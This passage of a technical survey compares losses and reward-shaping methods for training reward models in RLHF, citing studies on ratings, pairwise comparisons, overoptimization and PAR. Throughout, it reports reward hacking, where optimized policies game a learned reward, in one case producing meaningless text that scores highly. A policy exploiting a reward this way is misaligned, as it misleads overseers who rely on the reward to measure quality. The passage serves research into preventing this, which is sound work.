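For years, nobody could compare regression with the log loss fairly, because ratings and comparisons came from different datasets. Wang and colleagues collected both from the same annotators on the same responses, which gave 7,118 usable pairs. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss. The table gives the models' 2024 scores on RewardBench and on its Chat-Hard category, which includes comparisons of good answers with great ones.

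| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Log loss with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled log loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regression, then log loss | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression, then log loss with margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Regression, then scaled log loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regression and the scaled log loss performed almost equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss makes full use of it. Training a regression model further with the scaled loss worked better than either method alone, while the other losses did not improve on the regression model. The benefit did not clearly carry over to DPO, where versions based on the ordinary, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, with uncertainties of about 3 points.

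The models with similar accuracy produced very different rewards. The regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, while the final combined model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The combined model's training ended by extrapolating the change in weights by a factor of 1.52, which may have widened the range further.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, training 40 base models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the two versions of this dataset. Regression scored higher than the log loss on RewardBench for 37 of the models, and by an average of 13 points across all 40. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, regression scored 83.2 and the log loss 68.7.

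Most of that lead may come from the training set-up. The log loss models trained for one epoch on binary labels that didn't record how strong each preference was. The regression models trained for two epochs on ratings of several qualities, and the team chose the weights for combining those ratings using validation preferences. In batches of 64, regression got roughly 600 training steps from about 20,000 rated responses, while the log loss got about 100 from fewer than 7,000 pairs. Several log loss models scored below 58, not far above chance, which suggests they had barely learned the task.

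Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the difference shrinks for stronger base models and could disappear at 70 billion parameters, which would agree with the earlier result. Their figures support this only weakly, because Gemma-2 9B, the best base model under regression, had an above-average difference of 15.8 points.

### Training on both at once

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two kinds of judgment in one loss:

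log loss on comparisons + squared error on ratings.

A single network computes the features of a response. One output layer uses these features to produce the score for the log loss, and another uses them to predict ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The comparisons and ratings can cover different responses.

They tested the resulting reward models under optimization, using a 2-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. On prompts like those in the reward model's training data, the ordinary log loss led to overoptimization during reinforcement learning. With joint training, the gold score rose throughout reinforcement learning and in best-of-n up to n = 405.

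They then used prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, joint training again gave much better gold scores than every alternative they tried. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the log loss did not clearly lead to overoptimization either, but joint training still reached higher gold scores.

The ratings must have helped by changing the features that the two layers share. A bounded reward can't explain the result, because the score from the log loss layer alone, whose target is still unbounded, worked about as well as an average of both layers. In the first test with unfamiliar prompts, the team kept only ratings of responses that already appeared in the comparisons, so the benefit there came from extra labels, not extra responses. Training two separate models and averaging their scores was less reliable. In best-of-n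 it did worse than the log loss alone, because the separate ratings model was weak.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem stating that the average predicted rating is at least c times the log loss score minus a constant ε. They assume that the features are bounded, which bounds both scores, so some ε always satisfies the inequality. The theorem is therefore informative only if ε is small, and the experiments are better evidence.

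### Ratings or rating differences?

When developers have numerical ratings, they can fit either the ratings or the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out when each is better. They assume that the rating of response y to prompt x is

f(x, y) + b(x) + noise,

where f is a function that the model can learn and b is a disturbance that depends only on the prompt, such as its difficulty. The disturbance doesn't affect which response is best, and it cancels when we subtract one rating from another.

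Differences between prompts can mislead regression on ratings. Suppose a reward model can use only the length of a response. An easy prompt has a two-paragraph answer rated 4 and a one-paragraph answer rated 3. A hard prompt has a six-paragraph answer rated 2 and a five-paragraph answer rated 1. The longer answer is better by one point on both prompts, but the best straight line through the four ratings slopes down by 0.41 points per paragraph, because the hard prompt has longer answers and lower ratings. The model therefore prefers the worse answer on both prompts. Regression on the differences in rating and length within each prompt gives a slope of +1 and orders both pairs correctly.

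Lee and colleagues bound the average squared error that remains after subtracting each prompt's mean. Up to constant factors, when the model chooses from a finite set of functions, the bounds are

- ratings: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N] · L
- differences: [F²/N_x + (F·R + σ²)/N] · L.

N_x is the number of prompts, N is the total number of ratings, and σ² is the variance of the noise. F is the largest size of the model's outputs, and R is the largest size of the ratings. L grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. ε is the smallest average squared error that any available function could achieve on the true ratings, including the disturbance.

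The bound for differences doesn't contain the ε term, which doesn't shrink with more data. Its F·R term is also smaller, because it is divided by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. With 64 ratings per prompt, the F·R term is 64 times smaller.

Training on differences isn't always better than training on ratings, because subtraction also discards information. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times a feature, and the feature is 2 for one response in 100 and 1 for all the others. Every rating helps to estimate the weight, but a difference helps only if the pair contains one response of each kind, which happens 2% of the time. For models that are weighted sums of features, the bounds for ratings and differences both include a term for such rare but informative data. In this example, that term is about 13 times larger for differences. If the rare feature belongs to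 the prompt instead, the bound for ratings is the one that gets worse.

Simulations showed the same trade-off. Without a disturbance, regression on ratings chose better responses than regression on differences in every run with any informative pairs. As the disturbance grew, regression on differences overtook it.

Lee and colleagues used language models to generate 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and rated them with three existing reward models. They then trained simple linear scorers on up to 512 ratings per prompt. With 64 or more ratings per prompt, regression on differences chose better responses for all three reward models. At 512 ratings, it reduced the shortfall from the best choice by 10% to 24%. Human annotators rarely rate 64 answers to one prompt, so this advantage applies mainly to developers who get their ratings from a program or another model.

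### When good answers get the same rating

Ratings are often too coarse to separate good answers. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating. Regression on these ratings sets a target gap of zero for all of those pairs.

The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where the order of responses matters most for optimization. The highest rating, 4, means "perfectly helpful", so an even better answer can't score higher. Averaging ratings helps, but it takes many of them. Suppose 95% of annotators give an excellent answer a 4 and 80% give a very good answer a 4, with the rest giving 3s. Each answer would need about 37 ratings for the difference in averages to reach two standard errors. If 75% of people prefer the excellent answer when they see both, about 12 direct comparisons would be enough.

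Strength labels on pairs avoid the ceiling on individual ratings, but they are noisy. Wang and colleagues measured agreement of 0.489 for the raw preference labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.878 after they filtered the labels as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, dropping the 22% of pairs whose average label was near zero. Some of those pairs probably compared two excellent answers, so the filtering may have removed comparisons that a policy would later need.

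The exact strength label may not matter much, though. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, training with the ordinal loss still gave RewardBench scores between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing labels at random did more harm, but only when more than a quarter of them were replaced.

Training on ratings first and comparisons second is a practical compromise, because ratings set a common scale and comparisons can separate answers with equal ratings. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the second stage raised the Chat-Hard score from 84.2 to 85.7. It also reintroduced the log loss, which sets no upper limit on the gap between rewards. This helps explain why the final model's rewards spread so far beyond the original range of 0 to 4.

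## What experiments comparing losses have found

Reward models with almost the same accuracy can give very different rewards, as the models trained on HelpSteer2 did. Most experiments that compare losses still measure only accuracy on held-out pairs, because this takes little compute and no policy training.

### Eight losses on one dataset

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 preference pairs with eight different losses. Five of them have not come up before:

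- The focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − σ(z))^γ, so pairs that the model already orders confidently count for less. A second version reduces the weight only once the chosen response is ahead.
- The temperature-scaled log loss replaces the gap z with z/T.
- The tempered log loss is [1 − σ(z)^(1−t)]/(1 − t), with t below zero. It never exceeds 1/(1 − t), so it limits the penalty for a misordered pair.
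- Cross-entropy is −ln σ(r_chosen) − ln(1 − σ(r_rejected)). It ignores the gap and pushes every chosen response above zero and every rejected one below it.

The table lists their RewardBench scores and the gap that minimizes each loss for a pair with one label. The hinge and squared losses use a target gap of m.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
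| Log | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | infinite |
| Temperature-scaled log | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | infinite |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 | infinite |
| Focal, second version | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 | infinite |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 | m or more |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 | infinite |
| Squared | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | m |
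| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 | infinite |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the log loss is the best overall, but its lead is tiny. The temperature-scaled loss divides the gap by T, which only changes the unit of the reward scale, so it has the same target as the log loss. The two still differ by 1.5 points on Chat, about five of that category's 358 pairs. Without Chat, the temperature-scaled loss and both focal losses have higher averages than the log loss.

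The data mattered much more than the loss function. With the log loss, the same base model scored 88.1 when trained on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs. Removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3, a bigger change than the difference between the log loss and either focal loss. The dataset may also favor the log loss slightly, because Liu and colleagues kept only the adversarial safety pairs that an earlier version of their reward model, probably trained on the log loss, had ordered correctly.

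These RewardBench scores don't measure the size of the rewards. The scores for the log loss and the focal loss with γ = 2 differ by 0.2, but the two losses can produce very different reward gaps. In the simple gradient model used earlier, where the gap is the only parameter, a single label produces a gap of 9.2 by time 10,000 under the log loss. Under the focal loss, the gap is about 3.8 because the loss flattens much faster.

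### Log loss against plain classifiers

Cross-entropy scored far lower than the other losses on Chat but highest on Safety, possibly because a safety response can often be judged on its own. Refusing a harmful request is right whatever the alternative was. An ordinary chat answer may be better than one alternative and worse than another, which gives cross-entropy contradictory labels for the same answer.

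Yet a loss of the same kind beat the log loss in a much larger experiment. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, split each pair into two separate examples, one labeled as preferred and one as rejected. They trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, to predict the label from the prompt and response, and used each classifier's log-odds that the response was preferred as the reward. For comparison, they trained a small neural network on the log loss.

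More than 12,000 runs covered six language models, two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, four dataset sizes and six levels of label noise, with error rates from 5% to 38%. A gold model supplied the labels. Each reward model was tested by using it to pick the best of 500 responses and measuring the improvement in gold reward.

The classifiers generally did better, and their results fell less as the labels got noisier, but the log loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In a separate test at a fixed noise setting, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs.

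The results probably differ from Skywork's more because of the experimental set-up than because of the loss. Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of the text, while Liu and colleagues trained all of a 27-billion-parameter network. In Sun and colleagues' data, both responses in a pair came from the same language model, so a response's chance of winning was a fairly consistent measure of its quality. Skywork's data combined several sources with very different kinds of rejected responses.

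### When a correct ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. If the learned reward puts every pair in the same order as the true reward, it must be an increasing function of the true reward. The best response is then the same under both, so they argue that the change of scale "won't affect optimization results".

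A theorem shows that a model that agrees with the annotators will usually agree with the true ranking, but the guarantee is weak. If the model matches 99.5% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees the correct order for only 70% of pairs.

The argument holds for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but fails for training with a KL penalty, which weights each response by e^(r/β). For example, two reward models could rank four responses in the same order, W, X, Y, Z, with Z highest, and differ only in how far ahead they place Z.

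| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% |
| Even rewards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stretched rewards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Best-of-16, either reward | <0.1% | 2.8% | 82.3% | 14.9% |
| KL penalty, even, β = 1 | 17.1% | 27.9% | 48.1% | 6.9% |
| KL penalty, stretched, β = 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 91.6% |
| KL penalty, stretched, β = 2.4 | 29.9% | 27.2% | 26.1% | 16.8% |

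At β = 1, the policy writes Z 7% of the time under the even rewards and 92% of the time under the stretched ones. Tuning β doesn't make the policies match. Raising β to 2.4 for the stretched rewards gives the same KL divergence as the even rewards at β = 1 (0.375 nats), but the policy still writes Z more than twice as often, and Y about half as often, as it does under the even rewards.

If the even rewards are the true ones, the average true reward at that divergence is 1.45 with the even rewards and 1.30 with the stretched ones, compared with 0.71 for the reference model. The difference is larger when the shared ranking contains a mistake. If Z is really as bad as W, with a true reward of 0, best-of-16 averages 1.67 with either reward model. Under the KL penalty, the average is 1.24 with the even rewards and 0.79 with the stretched ones (0.11 at β = 1). The two reward models have the same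 accuracy on any set of test pairs.

The spacing between rewards is also hardest to learn at the top. For the log loss, Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the error in a reward gap that is proportional to the error in the predicted probability p, divided by p(1 − p). When p is 50%, an error of half a percentage point changes the gap by 0.02. When p is 99%, the same error changes a gap of 4.60 to 4.18 or 5.29. They therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

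### Accuracy and policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the optimized policy. They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the policy regret, which is how much less gold reward is gained by optimizing the proxy than by optimizing the gold model.

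The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Proxy reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies with quite different regret.

Wen and colleagues also found that the most informative test pairs for measuring accuracy compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, but the highest-ranked responses with middling ones for reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, so errors among the best responses matter more.

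Calibration error, which measures how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the actual frequencies, was a much worse predictor of the results, with a correlation of only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. This weakens one argument for the log loss, that it estimates probabilities well. But all ten models were trained with the same loss, the log loss with a penalty on squared rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how a less calibrated loss would have done.

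Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of each extra point of proxy reward that is real then depends only on accuracy. They solve for it numerically, but it has a simple form:

real share = cos²(π · accuracy).

This is 50% at an accuracy of 75%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. Some measured combinations were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as optimization got stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that independent normal noise can't cause such a fall.

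A low training loss is no safer a guide than high accuracy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) make this their subject in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, whose subtitle states that low training error does not guarantee low regret. As we saw earlier, the two can come apart when the reward model overrates a rare bad response. If the reference model writes that response with probability q and all other responses have equal rewards, an error of β · ln(1/q) points gives it about half of the optimized policy's output. About 2q of the training pairs contain it, so under the log loss the mistake adds only about

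2q · β · ln(1/q)

to the average loss. With β = 1, this is 0.0018 for a response written once in 10,000 samples and 0.00003 for one written once in a million. It goes to zero as the response becomes rarer, so no positive training loss is low enough to rule out this failure.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Spacing also affects how quickly a policy improves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the current policy's responses. If those rewards are nearly equal, reinforcement learning has little reason to favor one response over another, and the gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

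(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. In a simplified setting where each response has its own parameter, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

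To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold model. Five of the reward models used the log loss and differed only in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses instead of UltraFeedback. Another was the gold model with its rewards compressed but kept in the same order. They first put all the rewards on a common scale. The table gives accuracy on the policy's responses and on UltraFeedback's.

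| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies raised it more than the gold model did. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the one built to be accurate but to raise the gold reward slowly.

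Higher variance isn't always better. With long enough training, the gold reward leveled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not improve the gold reward.

A loss that limits the highest rewards can therefore slow training. In the earlier example of two good responses with true rewards of 5 and 3 and rivals at 0, the log loss put the two responses 2 points apart and the squared loss put them much closer. Even if we rescale the rewards so that the better response leads the rivals by 5 points under both losses, the gap between the two good responses is only 0.41 under the squared loss. For a policy that already writes both equally often, the reward variance is then about 23 times smaller than under the log loss, which raises Razin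 and colleagues' minimum training time by a factor of nearly 3.

### Overoptimization with three losses

The largest comparison of losses under optimization, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies directly on preference pairs. It tested DPO, which uses the log loss; IPO, which uses the squared loss; and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss. The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each combination of loss and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

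All three losses led to overoptimization, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, which allows more divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest policies began to decline almost immediately and moved further from the reference model than larger ones did at the same β.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. β may explain part of this difference. In this experiment, IPO's target is a change of 1/β in the log-odds of each pair, or 10 at β = 0.1. At that point, DPO's gradient is still more than half its initial strength. We would therefore expect IPO to stay closer to the reference model at the same β, whether or not it gets better results at a given divergence.

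Tang and colleagues compared a wider range of losses in a controlled test modeled on the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Performance again rose and then fell. The losses had similar trade-offs between performance and divergence, although the best β varied considerably across losses. Tang and colleagues also found similar performance on a summarization task after tuning β for each loss. This suggests that much of IPO's apparent advantage comes from comparing losses at the same β.

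The hinge loss results are also evidence that the log loss's infinite target is not the only cause of overoptimization. SLiC's loss stops decreasing once a gap reaches 1/β, yet SLiC behaved much like DPO. Of the three losses, only IPO's increases when a gap becomes too wide.

Neither accuracy nor training loss was a useful predictor of the resulting policy's quality. With DPO and SLiC, accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. With IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

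The team attributes overoptimization in these methods to responses that the data don't cover. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, policies trained with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the sequences in the pair fell.

### From implicit rewards to separate reward models

A policy trained this way defines an implicit reward for each response,

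r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

In theory, results about implicit rewards should carry over to separate reward models. Tang and colleagues prove that minimizing one of these losses over policies gives the same policy as minimizing it over reward models and then optimizing the resulting reward under a KL penalty. But the proof is about exact minimizers, and real training stops well short of them, on data that cover few of the possible responses.

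An implicit reward also can't have a heavy upper tail, whatever the loss. By the definition above, e^(r/β) equals π/π₀. Its average under the reference model is the normalizing total Z, which here is the sum of the policy's probabilities and so always equals 1. The chance of the reference model writing a response with an implicit reward above t is therefore at most e^(−t/β). This means experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC can't show whether a loss would produce a heavy upper tail in a separate reward model. The log loss can still widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards without limit by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero.

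Implicit reward models also generalize differently from separate ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same data and the log loss. The separate reward models were more accurate on paraphrased or translated test responses. The implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not the focus of the training data.

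Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each kind of model computes its reward. A separate reward model scores a summary of the whole response, so raising one response's reward tends to raise the rewards of responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words, so raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it.

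They also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model is at a disadvantage because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time, even though it could not produce a single correct route, and the separate reward model was right 98.0% of the time.

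*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the implicit reward learned by DPO consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model.

The finding that a bounded target doesn't prevent overoptimization is the most likely to carry over from direct training to separate reward models, because in both settings the squared loss doesn't directly restrain the scores of responses that were never compared. The ranking of the three losses is less likely to carry over, because with a separate reward model the KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes. This removes one of the weaknesses that the losses handle differently in direct training.

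### Few tests with reinforcement learning

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 change only the loss of a separate reward model and then track the true reward during reinforcement learning, partly because this can require so much training. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n because reinforcement learning would have required training a separate language model for each of their 12,000 set-ups. Nishimori and colleagues describe reward modeling as the foundation of policy optimization, but in their language-model experiments they applied their losses directly to the policy.

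Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a bounded reward gap. The gold reward leveled off under the log loss but kept rising when they added BSR, a penalty on a batch's average reward. That penalty mainly fixes the zero point of the scale, so the result doesn't show what bounding the gap would do. In the joint training by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the improved reward model also had extra labels.

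A cleaner experiment would train models with the log, squared and hinge losses on the same pairs from the same base model, tune β separately for each loss, and compare the true reward at equal KL divergence. It would need several random seeds, since results for different losses on fixed pairs often differ by no more than a few test examples.

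## Capping the reward after training

Developers can limit large rewards without changing the loss, by training the reward model on the ordinary log loss and transforming its score before passing it to the optimizer. Unlike a loss with a bounded target, the transformation applies to every response the policy generates, including those unlike anything in the training data.

### The formulas

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several transformations and proposes one called preference as reward (PAR). Another transformation in the comparison, the log-sigmoid, comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). PAR and the log-sigmoid both use r_ref, the score of a reference response to the same prompt. In the table, r_ref is 0, and the scores seen so far have a mean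 μ of 0, a standard deviation s of 2, and a range from −5 to 10.

| Transformation | Formula | r = −5 | r = 0 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, 5) | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − min)/(max − min) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln σ(r − r_ref) | −5.007 | −0.693 | −0.0067 | −0.00005 |
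| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 0.9933 | 0.99995 |

Min-max scaling has a maximum but never levels off. For a given range, it only divides the rewards by that range, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 15 in this example. It is also sensitive to outliers, since a single score of 100 would shrink the difference between r = 0 and r = 5 from 0.33 to 0.05.

Well above the reference, the log-sigmoid and PAR differ by almost exactly 1. Below it, PAR levels off at zero, while the log-sigmoid keeps falling in nearly a straight line.

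### From scores back to probabilities

PAR applies σ, the log loss's link function, to the difference in reward between the policy's response and a reference response. Its output is therefore the reward model's predicted probability that annotators would prefer the policy's response to the reference.

Subtracting r_ref is essential because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point. If one prompt's scores run from 8 to 12, a sigmoid without the subtraction maps them all above 0.999, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. Fu and colleagues found that this uncentered version did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference response.

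By default, PAR averages the probability over ten responses from the starting model, which gives a predicted win rate against that model. IPO optimizes the same kind of reward, but it gets its win rates from the labels, while PAR gets them from a Bradley–Terry model of the labels.

PAR also addresses the mismatch between the loss and the optimizer described earlier. At β = 1, widening a response's lead from 5 to 10 multiplies the policy's odds by 148 under the raw reward but by only 1.007 under PAR. The policy therefore barely responds to score differences in the range where training hardly constrained them.

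### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues start from the policy they want. They define a response as good if annotators would prefer it to the reference response. The target policy samples from the reference model's responses on the condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response y is then proportional to

π₀(y) · P(good given y)^(1/β),

where the exponent 1/β is an added control over the strength of optimization. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(u/β) for a reward u. The two match if u = ln P(good given y), which is ln σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model.

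Suppose two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the model's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid of the reward multiplies them by 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such answers apart.

The log-sigmoid can also be used to combine several reward models. If judgments of different qualities are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that a response is good in every respect. Suppose one response would beat its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another would beat them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw rewards have the same sum for both responses, but under the transformed rewards the first is 1.8 times as likely to be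 good in both respects.

In the experiments, a small PaLM 2 policy was trained with 220-million-parameter reward models. The helpfulness reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and the harmlessness reference was the score of a stock refusal. At every KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the raw reward. Because the policies were compared at equal divergence, the transformed reward can't have helped only by keeping the policy closer to the starting model.

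The result held with two judges, though one was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors with the smaller reward models. The policies also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Centering the rewards alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

### PAR in reinforcement learning

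Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, using win rates adjusted for answer length, and graded them on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
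|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| ℓ2 penalty in reward training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training with the unshaped reward ruined the policy. When asked for help with a presentation on chips in aerospace, the policy produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms.

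Clipping limits the reward at every step but did no better, probably because its limits follow the running mean. The ceiling rises with the policy's scores, so there is always more reward to gain. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking in a separate test. The ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large values while the reward model trains, also failed. It doesn't stop the policy from later finding responses that score much higher than any in the training data.

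Min-max scaling may work because it strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With the KL coefficient at 0.005, dividing rewards by a range of 20 has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the coefficient to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with untransformed rewards. PAR also shrinks the rewards, so some of its lead over the unshaped reward may come from a stronger relative KL penalty too. Fu and colleagues did not report tuning the coefficient separately for each method.

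These results come from the end of the epoch, not from each run's best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. When they extended training to two epochs, PAR's win rate stayed high while min-max scaling's declined.

### Is the critic the reason?

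If rewards lie between 0 and B, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this form in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. With B = 1 and β = 0.005, however, this bound allows 200 nats, far more than any useful policy needs. PAR's success must therefore come from what happens during training, not from the limit on the final policy.

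Fu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. PPO reinforces choices that turn out better than the critic predicted. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates.

They support this with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, the bound is 1,000,000, which is too loose to explain anything. A simpler argument gives a bound of ¼, because PAR's reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1.

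The experiments give the critic explanation more support. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Gemma2-2B trained with a critic-based algorithm ended with a win rate of 40% on the unshaped reward and about 74% with PAR. With GRPO, training stayed stable on both rewards.

Reward hacking can also occur without a critic. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained with GRPO, which has no critic, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended at about 62% with PAR. Qwen3 4B showed no sustained reward hacking, and the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

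The effect could also be smaller under GRPO because GRPO divides the gap between each response's reward and the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the saturation. Suppose five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference. PAR gives them rewards between 0.9933 and 0.9999, but after the division the best response still has an advantage of 0.81, compared with 1.41 for raw rewards. Running GRPO without this division would help separate the two explanations.

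### Capping each reward or the average

The cap has to apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn against the reverse order, where the objective is a bounded function of the policy's average reward. For example, a policy that gets a reward of 1,000 from a hack 1% of the time and 0 otherwise averages 10, which is higher than the average of 2 for a policy that raises every response from 0 to 2.

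| | Hacks 1% of the time | Improves every response |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 10 | 2 |
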